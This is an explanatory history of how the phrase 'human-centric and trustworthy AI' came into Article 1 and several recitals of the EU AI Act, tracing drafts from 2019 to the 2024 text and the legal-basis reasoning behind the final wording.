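# How "human-centric AI" entered Article 1 and the recitals of the EU AI Act

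## Where the phrase came from and how the Commission used it in 2021

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and adds transparency duties and rules for general-purpose models. Article 1(1), as reproduced on the *Article 1* page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the regulation two purposes, to make the EU's internal market work better and to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The law is to pursue both aims "while ensuring a high level of protection" for health, safety and the rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter), and while supporting innovation. Article 1(2) lists the regulation's contents in seven points.

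The Act does not define "human-centric". The legal scholar Krištofík (2026) observes in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that Article 1 mentions the concept in a single clause, without elaboration. Readers have to look to older documents for its meaning, and can understand its place in Article 1 only by comparing the earlier drafts.

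### How an EU regulation comes about

As a rule, only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, can ask for one under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) but cannot propose one itself. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, must both approve the same text. The European Parliament's briefing *Artificial intelligence act* describes the two as "on equal footing". Parliament votes on amendments to the Commission's text, and the Council agrees on its own negotiating position, called the general approach. Negotiators from both then meet the Commission in closed talks, called trilogues, to agree on one version. EU Monitor's *COM(2021)206* (2021) dates the AI Act proposal to 21 April 2021 and the regulation to 13 June 2024, a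 little over three years later. A regulation applies directly across the EU, as IRIS Merlin's *European Commission* noted of the proposal, so national parliaments do not have to turn it into national law.

Every EU regulation gives its reasons in recitals, the numbered paragraphs after the word "Whereas". Its binding rules are in the articles, which follow the formula "HAVE ADOPTED THIS REGULATION". Drafters write "should" in a recital and "shall" in an article. A recital may influence how a court reads an article, but it imposes no duty of its own.

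A Commission proposal also comes with an explanatory memorandum, in which the Commission argues its case to the other institutions. The memorandum is not part of the regulation that Parliament and the Council adopt, so it matters whether a word like "human-centric" appears in the memorandum, a recital or an article.

### Two definitions and a brand

In its 2019 policy paper *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission traces the idea to its April 2018 AI strategy, which it says "places people at the centre of the development of AI". Parliament had already used almost the same word in a resolution on industrial policy, which called for "ethical" and "human-centred" AI. It adopted the resolution on 12 February 2019 by 572 votes to 54, with 45 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want artificial intelligence to be 'made in Europe', 'ethical' and 'human-centred'*.

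The fullest definitions came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission had appointed in 2018. The group published draft ethics guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. Its main term was "trustworthy AI". The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and lists seven specific requirements for it, beginning with human agency and oversight.

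The experts used "human-centric" more loosely, and Krištofík finds several formulations of it in the guidelines. Near the start, they tied human-centric AI to the service of humanity and the common good. On page 10, they described an approach in which the human being has "a unique and inalienable moral status of primacy" in civil, political, economic and social life. On page 12, they said a human-centric design "leaves meaningful opportunity for human choice".

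The longest version is in the glossary at the back, where a human-centric approach "strives to ensure that human values are central" to how people develop, deploy, use and monitor AI systems by ensuring respect for fundamental rights. These include the rights in the EU treaties and the Charter, which share a foundation in human dignity. The approach also includes consideration for the natural environment, the other living beings "that are part of the human ecosystem", and the flourishing of future generations.

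These formulations express slightly different ideas. The claim on page 10 is that the human being ranks first. The glossary entry keeps the "unique and inalienable moral status" but drops the words "of primacy", and much of it concerns rights that EU law already protects. A drafter looking for an enforceable rule could use the remark about human choice, but it is much harder to see how an inspector would check whether a product respects a person's moral status.

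Krištofík objects that even the glossary entry values nature only for the sake of people, and the phrase "human ecosystem" supports this objection. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, nevertheless chose the entry's definition as the most useful for policymaking when it compared the glossaries in European and international policy documents. That makes it the closest thing to an official definition, though it comes from non-binding guidelines.

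In its own paper, dated the same day as the guidelines, the European Commission wrote more plainly that AI is "a tool that has to serve people" and should enhance their abilities, not replace them. The Commission also connected "human-centric" and "trustworthy", the two adjectives now paired in Article 1, but its reasoning was circular. It called trust "a prerequisite to ensure a human-centric approach to AI", yet it also held that technology is "worthy of the public's trust" because it puts people at its centre. This mutual dependence may be one reason the two terms appear together.

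The pairing also had a commercial side. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* expressed hope for "a unique brand of AI". The Commission took this up and expected European companies to gain a competitive advantage from "a brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI". From 2019 on, the phrase named both an ethical standard and something Europe hoped to sell. Promoting its "uptake" fits the second use better than the first.

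### Parliament's draft regulation of 2020

On 20 October 2020 Parliament adopted resolution 2020/2012(INL) by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, asking the Commission for a binding regulation on the ethics of AI. The European Parliament's summary, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), lists "human-centric, human-made and human-controlled" technology as the first principle. Parliament attached a complete draft regulation to the resolution. The Legal Affairs Committee had published this draft twelve days earlier in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020). The Spanish member Ibán García del Blanco was rapporteur, responsible for steering the text through Parliament.

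Article 7 of the draft, "Human-centric and human-made artificial intelligence", required developers, deployers and users to guarantee "full human oversight at any time" and to make it possible for people to regain full control when needed, if necessary by altering or halting the technology. The word "human-centric" occurs only in the heading, and the text beneath it does not address moral status, dignity or well-being. Among the expert group's formulations, the remark about leaving room for human choice is the closest to these duties.

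Article 7 also applied only to high-risk technologies, meaning those with a significant risk of causing injury or harm in breach of fundamental rights and safety rules. An annex was to list the sectors and uses in question. For these technologies, national supervisory authorities would have assessed compliance with Articles 6 to 12, and people could have sought redress under Article 13 for harm caused by a breach.

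Recital 12 mentioned a "general obligation" to develop, deploy and use all AI "in a human-centric manner". The corresponding Article 5, which applied to any AI, required "full respect of human dignity, autonomy and safety" along with the other rights in the Charter, but did not use the word "human-centric". Article 4 defined fifteen terms, from "artificial intelligence" to "good governance", but did not define "human-centric".

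Article 1 of the committee's draft, headed "Purpose", did not contain the phrase. Its stated aim was to establish a regulatory framework of "ethical principles and legal obligations" for AI. The phrase was instead the title of another binding article. The resolution that the European Parliament (2020) adopted in plenary kept Articles 1, 5 and 7 and recital 12 of the draft. In the 2024 Act, the phrase appears in the purpose clause itself.

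### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

On 20 April 2021, the day before the Commission presented its proposal, García del Blanco repeated the demand in a Euronews interview, *Artificial intelligence must always be designed to benefit humans, says MEP* (2021). The rapporteur said AI "must always have a human-centered perspective" and contrasted this with the mass surveillance of citizens in countries like China. The Commission's proposal had 85 articles and nine annexes, according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021).

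In its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal, the Commission stated that it had taken Parliament's 2020 resolution into account. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had made a political commitment on resolutions of this kind. The Commission added the qualification "in full respect of proportionality, subsidiarity and better law making principles", which left it plenty of room to depart from Parliament's draft.

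In the memorandum's section on the reasons for the law, the Commission wrote that AI should be "a tool for people" and a force for good, "with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being". The 2019 paper uses that last phrase word for word in its explanation of the human-centric approach. Parliament had used a close variant in its resolution, and by 2021 the wording was a stock formula.

In the next sentence, the Commission concluded that rules for AI "should therefore be human centric", so that people can trust that the use of the technology is safe and lawful. This departs from the earlier texts by applying the adjective to the rules, whereas in 2019 it had described AI or an approach to AI.

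The small shift from human-centric AI systems to human-centric rules changes who could fall short. A developer can fail to build a human-centric system, and a regulator could in principle point to the failure, but a requirement that the rules be human-centric applies to the legislature, so a company cannot breach it. The difference may mean little, because the word "therefore" links the sentence to a claim about what AI itself should be, and the memorandum's drafters may not have weighed each adjective. Even so, of the two terms in the 2019 brand, only "trustworthy" still described the product. In the same document the Commission wrote of "a legal framework for trustworthy AI" and of a single market for "lawful, safe and trustworthy AI applications".

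The Commission kept part of what Parliament had put under the heading "human-centric". Its requirements for high-risk systems include human oversight, under that name, alongside data quality, documentation, transparency, accuracy and robustness. The list does not repeat Parliament's "full" or "at any time". The Commission kept less of the general duty in Parliament's Article 5. For systems outside the high-risk class, it proposed "only very limited transparency obligations".

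In a white paper of February 2020, the Commission aimed both to promote the uptake of AI and to address the risks of certain uses. In the memorandum, it presented the 2021 proposal as a way to achieve the second aim, through what it called an "ecosystem of trust". Article 1(1) now includes the first aim as well, in the words "promote the uptake". The two were never fully separate, since the Commission also argued that trust would encourage people to adopt AI and that a patchwork of national rules would slow uptake. But in 2021 it treated uptake as an expected benefit of the law, not as its purpose.

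That purpose was the proper functioning of the internal market, which the Commission called the "primary objective". It based the proposal mainly on Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that the market works. Some member states were already considering their own rules, and the Commission expected these to fragment the market and leave providers and users unsure which law applied to them. It added Article 16 TFEU, on data protection, as the basis for the specific limits on police use of remote biometric identification.

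A law under Article 114 has to serve the market, which partly explains the Commission's choice of words. But Parliament's 2020 draft was also based on Article 114, and its purpose clause did not mention the market. The legal basis therefore left drafters some freedom in how they stated the law's purpose.

The Commission stated the proposal's purpose in recital 1, which the European Parliament's *Amendments 310* (2022) reproduces. The recital opens with the words "The purpose of this Regulation is to improve the functioning of the internal market". It then gives the means, a uniform legal framework. Article 1 of the proposal, headed "Subject matter", did not state a purpose. It was a list introduced by the words "This Regulation lays down:", as shown in a working paper with Italy's comments, the Council of the EU's *IT comments on Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)*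 (2021).

Both openings are now in Article 1 of the Act. Paragraph 1 begins with the same fourteen words as the Commission's recital, and paragraph 2 begins with the same four words as the Commission's original Article 1. After those fourteen words, the recital went on to a uniform legal framework, but paragraph 1 goes on to the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI. In March 2022, García del Blanco and three colleagues on Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee tabled an amendment to the recital.

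## What Parliament and the Council each asked for in 2022 and 2023

Lawyers outside Parliament also disliked the market language at the front of the 2021 draft. Cserne, Ducato and Živković saw a danger that framing the law as market integration "obscures the aim of rights-protection and confuses non-expert readers". They wrote this in *Commentary to the Commission's proposal for the "AI Act"*, a response from the University of Aberdeen's Centre for Commercial Law.

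Most of the draft's provisions concerned "the placing on the market, putting into service or use" of AI. Many high-risk uses, however, take place outside any market. Law enforcement is one example, and medical diagnostic systems are another unless "market" is defined very broadly. Cserne and colleagues thought the repeated phrase did not make it clear enough that the draft applied to such uses too.

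They accepted that market law can put real limits on business, as the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices do. But they worried that if the Act harmonised the field completely, member states might lose the power to make stricter national rules for AI outside the high-risk class, where the draft required very little. A new opening sentence could clear up the confusion about the law's aim, but it could not restore that power. The group also wanted the legislators to ensure that "the human-centred approach is embedded in practice", which an opening sentence cannot do alone.

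### The phrase in committee

García del Blanco's amendment of March 2022 kept the internal market at the start of recital 1. Tiemo Wölken, René Repasi and Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques also signed it, according to the European Parliament. The four asked for a legal framework "based on ethical principles", according to Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2021/0106(COD)*, and added the environment, democracy and the rule of law to the interests that the law protects. They did not use "human-centric", although García del Blanco had led work on the 2020 draft, which used the term as the title of a binding article.

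Another amendment from the same day, also under Leitão-Marques's name, went much further. Under it, all AI systems were to respect a set of ethical principles, and codes of conduct reflecting those principles "should be mandatory for the development, deployment and use of all AI systems".

The Legal Affairs Committee could only advise. The committees on the internal market and consumer protection and on civil liberties, justice and home affairs led the work. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs*, drafted by Axel Voss and dated 12 September 2022, changed "Union values" in recital 1 to "Union principles and democratic values". It left the internal market in first place and did not take up the wording about ethical principles.

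Further down, in point (a) of the list in Article 1, the committee did insert "human-centric and trustworthy" before "artificial intelligence systems ('AI systems')", for which the Commission had announced harmonised rules. Because the abbreviation came straight after the longer description, a literal reader could conclude that the law regulated only systems that were already human-centric and trustworthy, and left out the manipulative ones that Article 5 banned. A court would hardly have read it that way, since Article 3 defined an AI system separately and without the adjectives. But the phrase fits badly into a list of what a law covers, and needs a verb such as "promote" to turn it into an aim.

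The committee added three more points to the same list: a high level of protection for public interests such as health, safety, fundamental rights and the environment, measures to support innovation, and provisions on an independent European Artificial Intelligence Board. The points on protection and innovation, together with the amended point (a), contain most of what Parliament put into its purpose clause nine months later, but not the idea of uptake.

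In a new recital 48a, the committee wrote that human oversight "aims at serving human-centric objectives", and that the people who carry it out need training, staff and the authority to do the job. This is one of the few places where a drafter tied "human-centric" to something an inspector could check. The committee's broadest proposal was a new Article 4a with general principles for all AI, which operators "shall respect" as part of "a coherent human-centric European approach to ethical and trustworthy Artificial Intelligence".

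The lead committees' rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Their draft report came out on 20 April 2022, according to a joint statement by civil society groups on the website of AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making. The groups asked members to support amendments "which centre people affected by AI systems". When the rapporteurs presented their report on 11 May, Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'* noted that the draft kept the "human-based approach" of the Commission's text.

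Members then tabled some 3,000 amendments, which the two committees debated on 30 June, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. One, dated 13 June and again under Leitão-Marques's name, still began recital 1 with the internal market and did not contain the phrase. In another amendment of the same date, also reproduced by Parltrack, the "foundational ambition for 'Trustworthy AI'" is attributed to the Commission's expert group.

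It is unclear who first proposed the phrase for Article 1. The Legal Affairs opinion came after the June amendments, so it cannot settle this, and the amendments that Parliament finally adopted do not name any members. The purpose clause is best treated as the joint work of the lead committees. They approved their report on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. In the version published later that month (European Parliament, 2023), recital 1 already began with the uptake of "human centric and trustworthy" AI.

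### A purpose clause without the internal market

On 14 June 2023 the full Parliament adopted the amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Four of the amendments matter most for the history of the phrase.

Parliament's Amendment 140 placed a new paragraph before the list in Article 1. The paragraph gives the regulation two grammatically equal purposes. One is "to promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The other is to give health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment strong protection against harmful effects of AI systems. Support for innovation follows in a subordinate clause, and the paragraph does not mention the internal market.

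The Commission had already combined these aims in recital 5 of its 2021 proposal, where it said the EU needed a legal framework "to foster the development, use and uptake of artificial intelligence in the internal market" while meeting a high level of protection for public interests. Parliament moved both aims into a binding article, dropped the reference to the internal market, and specified that the AI to be promoted should be human-centric and trustworthy. The Commission's recital covered the uptake of AI in general, whereas under Parliament's wording the law has no stated aim of spreading AI that is neither human-centric nor trustworthy.

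Parliament treated the market differently in Amendment 3, its new version of recital 1. The recital begins with the same two purposes, but the subordinate clause is longer and reads "while supporting innovation and improving the functioning of the internal market". Improving the internal market, which was the regulation's whole purpose in the Commission's recital, is the last item in this sentence. The next sentence covers the free movement of AI-based goods and services.

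Parliament did not explain this difference between the article and the recital in its amendments, but one plausible reason is the legal basis. Parliament kept Article 114 TFEU in recital 2, along with the Commission's argument about fragmentation. A law based on Article 114 that never gave the market as an aim would have been open to challenge, and the recital reduced that risk while leaving Article 1 free for other purposes. In a new recital 2a, Parliament also invoked Article 16 TFEU for the whole regulation, not only for the limits on biometric identification, reasoning that many AI systems process personal data.

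These changes address the Aberdeen group's first complaint quite fully. Someone who read only Parliament's Article 1 would learn that the law protects rights, but not that it was a market measure. In its summary of the vote, Parliament also gave the regulation's aim without mentioning the internal market.

Parliament partly addressed the group's worry about national rules by adding a paragraph to Article 2 that allowed member states to keep or introduce laws more favourable to workers where employers use AI. This addition had no connection with the purpose clause. Parliament also qualified the longer list of protected interests at the end of recital 1, explaining that the law addressed the concerns about democracy, the rule of law and the environment in "the critical sectors and use cases listed in the annexes".

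### A "human-centric technology" and Article 4a

In Amendment 15, Parliament added a recital 4a stating that, "as a pre-requisite, artificial intelligence should be a human-centric technology". Parliament explained this to mean that AI "should not substitute human autonomy or assume the loss of individual freedom" ("assume" presumably means "entail") and should "primarily serve the needs of the society and the common good".

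The Commission had called for human-centric rules in its 2021 memorandum, but here Parliament again applied "human-centric" to the technology. The reference to the common good is close to the expert group's first formulation. The sentence about autonomy is more specific, because it describes something a system could do wrong. However, it appears only in a recital, and "primarily" leaves open how far an AI product may serve its maker's interests before it stops being human-centric.

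For a duty, Parliament turned to the Legal Affairs Committee's idea of general principles. Amendment 213 inserted Article 4a, "General principles applicable to all AI systems". All operators "shall make their best efforts" to develop and use AI systems and foundation models in line with six principles. Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Parliament explained each principle briefly:

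- **Human agency and oversight:** AI is a tool that "serves people, respects human dignity and personal autonomy", and humans can appropriately control and oversee it.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** operators minimise unintended harm, and systems withstand attempts to alter them for unlawful use.
- **Privacy and data governance:** operators follow existing privacy and data protection rules and use data of high quality and integrity.
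- **Transparency:** systems are traceable and explainable to an appropriate degree, and people know when they are dealing with an AI system.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** operators include diverse actors, promote equal access, and avoid discriminatory impacts and biases that the law prohibits.
- **Social and environmental well-being:** AI is sustainable and benefits all human beings, and operators monitor its long-term effects on individuals, society and democracy.

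The six principles correspond to the expert group's requirements for trustworthy AI, except the seventh, accountability, which is missing. In the opening sentence, Parliament used the Legal Affairs Committee's words to describe them as a framework that promotes "a coherent human-centric European approach". The binding text therefore came close to defining "human-centric". On this reading, the approach consists of all six principles. The first comes closest to defining the word itself, and it echoes the Commission's 2019 description of AI as a tool that has to serve people.

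"Best efforts" is weaker than the committee's "shall respect". Lawyers commonly distinguish between a duty to reach a result and a duty to try, and Parliament chose the second. The wording also fits some operators poorly, because Parliament's definition included importers and distributors, who may neither develop nor use the systems they handle. In recital 9a, which accompanies the article, the committee had written that AI systems "should respect" the principles. Parliament softened this into a badly drafted sentence in which the AI systems themselves "should make best efforts".

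In the second paragraph of Article 4a, Parliament explained how operators could meet the principles. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems comply through the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and the related obligations, and providers of foundation models comply through Articles 28 to 28b. For all AI systems, operators can apply the principles through certain other provisions, technical standards or codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations under this Regulation".

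Those words remove most of the obligation that "shall" appears to impose. If a company makes a low-risk chatbot and ignores the principle of social well-being, an authority can enforce little under Article 4a, because the company has only the obligations it already had under other articles. The final words are in the sentence on standards and codes, so a lawyer could argue that the duty in paragraph 1 stands by itself. But that sentence begins "For all AI systems", so it is hard to see which systems it would leave out.

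The Legal Affairs Committee and the plenary both contributed to the weakness. The committee had combined "shall respect" with a second paragraph that only "strongly encouraged" operators of AI outside the high-risk class to apply the principles voluntarily. The larger retreat was from the March 2022 amendment, which called for mandatory codes of conduct for all AI. By September the codes were voluntary, and by June 2023 Parliament had explicitly ruled out new obligations.

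Article 4a might still have had an effect through its third paragraph. This would have required the Commission and a new AI Office to incorporate the principles when they asked for technical standards, and the European standards organisations to treat them as "outcome-based objectives" when they wrote standards for high-risk systems. The paragraph did not mention best efforts. The principles would have affected manufacturers mainly through the standards they followed to show that a product complied. Parliament reinforced the link in recital 13 by asking that the common standards for high-risk AI be consistent with the expert group's ethics guidelines.

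### The debate of June 2023 and the Council's position

Parliament debated the text the day before the vote. According to the record, European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), no speaker discussed the wording of the purpose clause or explained why it no longer mentioned the internal market. Members did give reasons for the ideas behind the clause.

Benifei, opening the debate in Italian, called human beings and their fundamental rights the fixed point of Parliament's position and said they must remain at the centre of the European approach. He listed the environment, democracy and the rule of law among the aims Parliament had added, and mentioned the environmental risks of training models on billions of data points. Tudorache spoke of developing AI "with humankind and human interests at the very centre", and contrasted Parliament's text with mass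 surveillance and social scoring in China.

Josianne Cutajar, speaking for the transport committee, made the clearest case for "uptake". Cutajar wanted "human-centric models, keeping people in the driver's seat", and argued that clear responsibility and liability would create trust among consumers and investors, "incentivising the uptake of technologies" that improve people's lives. Pilar del Castillo Vera, speaking in Spanish, similarly argued that AI cannot reach its potential if people distrust its use. The Commission had made this argument in 2019 and 2021, and it explains why a drafter might put uptake and human-centric AI in one sentence.

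Voss was not persuaded that the balance was right. He said the Commission's 2020 white paper had promised both an "ecosystem of excellence" and an "ecosystem of trust", but only the second was left, along with proposals that often sprang from fear. From the left, Kateřina Konečná objected that AI used to judge job applicants or decide on dismissals would not automatically count as high-risk, and that employers could monitor staff without their consent. Neither mentioned the new purpose clause, and its wording would not have provided the practical help for companies that Voss wanted or the stricter rules that Konečná wanted.

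Much of the debate concerned facial recognition in public places, where members who agreed that AI should be human-centric disagreed about policy. Jeroen Lenaers, of the centre-right European People's Party, called for "a human-centred approach" and then argued that the police should be able to use the technology to find missing children and prevent terrorist attacks. Dino Giarrusso, an independent, said that AI in Europe must be anthropocentric and then expressed concern about the spread of facial recognition. Both put people first, but Lenaers was thinking of the children the police might rescue and Giarrusso of the people such tools might be used against. The term suited both sides of the main dispute, which may be why nobody contested it.

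After the vote, the Social Democrats' S&D Group said in *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence* that it had successfully pushed for the law to cover risks to the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Two of its members, García del Blanco and Leitão-Marques, had signed the amendment with those three additions in March 2022.

The Council adopted its general approach in December 2022, six months before Parliament voted. A commentary on the legal website Chambers describes Parliament's text as a significant departure from both the Council's version and the Commission's, chiefly in how it defined and classified AI systems. In the debate, members expected a fight with the governments over surveillance. Rob Rooken, a conservative, said that the Commission and the Council wanted to allow biometric identification after the event in exceptional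 cases. Benifei promised to resist the Council on biometric surveillance and also named generative AI and the new assessments of effects on fundamental rights as points to defend, but he did not list the purpose clause among them.

Parliament's minutes record that immediately after the vote of 14 June, Tudorache asked the chamber to refer the text back to committee for negotiations with the other institutions, and the chamber agreed. The vote did not adopt the law, and the S&D Group expected the trilogues to begin the same day.

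## What the final negotiations kept, moved and cut

The first trilogue took place on 14 June 2023, right after Parliament's vote. The negotiators met again on 18 July, 2 and 3 October, and 24 October, and the fifth and last round ran from 6 to 8 December. They worked from a four-column table showing the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position, the Council's position and the draft agreement. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi later published the table's final version, which was 892 pages long, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*.

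Earlier versions come with notes from the Council's Presidency, then held by Spain, to the member states' ambassadors. One note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), is dated 25 September, and the Council issued another under the same title on 24 November. The notes show when most changes to the purpose clause were made, but they seldom include the reasons.

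The Council's column is blank beside Parliament's purpose clause. The governments had unanimously agreed on their position in December 2022 without giving Article 1 a purpose or changing the Commission's recital 1. So only Parliament brought "human-centric" into the talks on Article 1.

By 25 September the opening of the draft agreement was close to its final form. It listed the internal market first, then the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI, and then, after "while", the protected interests. The Presidency asked the ambassadors whether they could accept the new opening "with references to democracy and rule of law". It did not ask about "human-centric", which suggests that the governments did not object to the term. It also presented the clause together with the national security exemption, on which it needed a deal with Parliament, so the governments may have traded wording in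 one for wording in the other.

The October talks on the law's subject matter and scope failed. In November the clause had almost the same wording and was still marked in red as unsettled text. But the Presidency no longer listed it among the twelve topics for the last trilogue, which included the national security exemption.

### From the deal to the Official Journal

The negotiators settled all the political questions in the December round and brought the recitals into line with the articles in January 2024. On 26 January the Presidency, by then held by Belgium, analysed the result for the ambassadors in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2024).

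The ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, according to NYU's *EU to Adopt Sweeping Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. A source quoted in Agence Europe's *AI Act member states give green light to political agreement* said the agreement was unanimous and came with a declaration restating some governments' wishes. Parliament adopted the law on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council followed on 21 May, the two institutions signed the Act on 13 June, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July, according to European Sources Online.

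The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its first chapter, which contains Article 1, has applied since 2 February 2025, according to KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal*. The first change in the 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, is to point (g) of Article 1(2), so the amendment does not change the purpose clause.

The table compares fragments of Parliament's text of June 2023 with their counterparts in the Act.

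| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First purpose in Article 1 | "to promote the uptake" | "to improve the functioning of the internal market" |
| Protection in Article 1 | "and to ensure a high level" | "while ensuring a high level" |
| Democracy and the environment in Article 1 | "fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the environment" | "enshrined in the Charter, including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection" |
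| AI as a human-centric technology | Recital 4a: "should not substitute human autonomy" | Recital 6: "should serve as a tool for people" |
| The EU's ambition for AI | Recital 5: "the AI made in Europe" | Recital 8: "the European human-centric approach to AI" |
| General principles | Article 4a: "shall make their best efforts" | Recital 27: "non-binding ethical principles" |

### Why the market had to be in the sentence

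A law based on Article 114 TFEU must genuinely aim to improve the internal market. The Court of Justice held this in October 2000 in the first Tobacco Advertising case (C-376/98). The EU had used what is now Article 114 to adopt a directive banning nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. Germany challenged the directive, and the Court annulled it.

The Court held that the treaty gives the EU no general power to regulate the market. Differences between national laws do not justify a measure on their own, and neither does an abstract risk that they will hinder trade. The EU may act to prevent future obstacles to trade only if they are likely. A ban on tobacco advertisements in magazines could meet this test because magazines cross borders, but a ban on advertisements on hotel ashtrays and parasols could not, because it did nothing to help trade in those products. The directive also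 did not guarantee free movement for products that complied with it.

The Court allowed a law to have aims besides the market. If a measure meets the conditions, protecting health can still be a decisive factor in the legislature's choices. Parliament's version of Article 1 might therefore have survived a challenge, since judges look at the aim and content of the whole law and Parliament had kept the market in its recitals. But a challenger could have pointed out that the binding article on the law's purpose did not mention the market. The final version of the article does mention it, which removes that argument.

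The legal basis also narrowed after June 2023, when Parliament wanted Article 16 TFEU, on data protection, to support the whole regulation. In recital 3 of the final text, prepared for signature in May 2024, Article 16 is the basis only for certain limits on police use of AI for remote biometric identification, individual risk assessment and biometric categorisation. Article 114 is the basis for nearly everything else.

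Promoting uptake could not have justified the regulation on its own. It looks like industrial policy, and Article 173 TFEU, the treaty's article on industry, rules out harmonising national laws. The health article in the tobacco case contained a similar exclusion, and the Court held that the EU may not use another article to get around it. A regulation whose stated purpose was to spread human-centric AI, with no market aim, would have been open to the same objection.

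The negotiators also kept two passages from the Commission's proposal that help on this point. According to recital 3, some member states "have already explored" national rules for AI, which makes future obstacles to trade look likely. Recital 1 also states that the regulation ensures the free movement of AI-based goods and services across borders, a kind of guarantee the tobacco directive lacked. But a recital cannot create such a guarantee, so a court would still have to find it in the articles.

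The most likely explanation for the market coming first is that the Commission and the Council both began recital 1 with it, and the negotiators attached Parliament's phrase to that opening. This is an inference, because the Presidency's notes give no reason for the order. The Court's test doesn't explain the order either, since it concerns whether the aim is genuine, wherever it appears in the sentence.

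### Democracy after the word "including"

In January 2024 the Presidency partly explained the other large change in Article 1(1). It described the clause to the governments as a "high-level statement" and added that all later references to the risks covered by the law included only health, safety and fundamental rights, "in line with the Council's mandate". Parliament could show that the Act's first sentence mentions democracy, the rule of law and the environment, but the governments kept them out of the later wording on risk.

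Parliament wanted Article 9, on risk management for high-risk AI, to require providers to identify risks to democracy, the rule of law and the environment as well as to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the September table the negotiators put the whole list in square brackets, to be settled later, and the final article includes only health, safety and fundamental rights. Under Article 9, a company that sells software for screening job applications must therefore look for risks to the applicants' rights but does not have to assess the emissions from training the model.

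The operative text still mentioned the environment. Under the November draft, serious damage to the environment counted as a "serious incident", wording that the Council had supplied. In its summary of the March vote, the European Parliament also still listed the environment, democracy and the rule of law among the things that high-risk systems could harm.

The new position of democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection in Article 1(1) is legally awkward. Parliament had placed them beside fundamental rights, but in the Act they come after "fundamental rights enshrined in the Charter, including", as though they were examples of such rights. The Charter's preamble mentions democracy and the rule of law, and its Article 37 deals with environmental protection, but individuals cannot claim any of the three as a right, as they can privacy. Training a large model, for example, may use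 a great deal of energy without infringing anyone's rights. Parliament's wording covered that kind of harm directly, whereas a lawyer relying on the final wording would first have to connect the harm to the Charter.

The September and November drafts had "sustainability" where the Act has "environmental protection". The Presidency did not explain the change. The negotiators may have wanted a term from the Charter, which uses "Environmental protection" as the heading of Article 37.

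It would be unwise to rest a legal argument on the change from "to ensure" to "while ensuring" in Article 1. In Parliament's version, protecting people was a purpose equal to promoting uptake, and in the Act it is grammatically a condition on the two purposes before it. But the Presidency told the governments that a high level of protection was "one of the purposes" of the law. The final recital 1 also supports reading protection as a purpose, because between January and May 2024 the drafters made it a separate purpose "to protect against" the harmful effects of AI. The lawyer-linguists, who revise the wording of EU laws before adoption, were probably only repairing a long sentence.

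### The phrase in recitals 1, 6, 8 and 176

Recital 1 pairs "human centric", without a hyphen, with "trustworthy", as Article 1(1) does. Recital 2 is similar in content but uses only "trustworthy". Parliament had wanted the Union to be a leader "in the field", and the recital now refers to a leader "in the uptake of trustworthy AI". Nothing indicates that the drafters left out "human-centric" on purpose, and the omission suggests that they did not think the two adjectives had to appear together.

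The pair appears again near the end of the preamble, in the passage on subsidiarity. Under this principle, the EU may act in areas outside its exclusive powers only where the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves. The European Commission's *Recital 176* repeats almost the whole purpose clause as "the objective of this Regulation" and concludes that the Union can achieve it better. Human-centric AI is therefore part of the stated case for having an EU law. The argument is easy to follow for the market, since no single country can remove differences between twenty-seven sets of rules. It is less clear why a country could not promote human-centric AI within its own borders, and the recital's only explanation is the standard phrase "scale or effects".

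In Recital 6, the negotiators kept Parliament's opening, including the sentence that AI should be "a human-centric technology". They replaced Parliament's next lines, on human autonomy and the common good, and its call for safeguards to ensure "ethically embedded" AI. In the published version, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 6*, AI should instead be "a tool for people", with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being. The recital thus explains Parliament's term "human-centric" in words very close to those of the Commission's 2021 explanatory memorandum.

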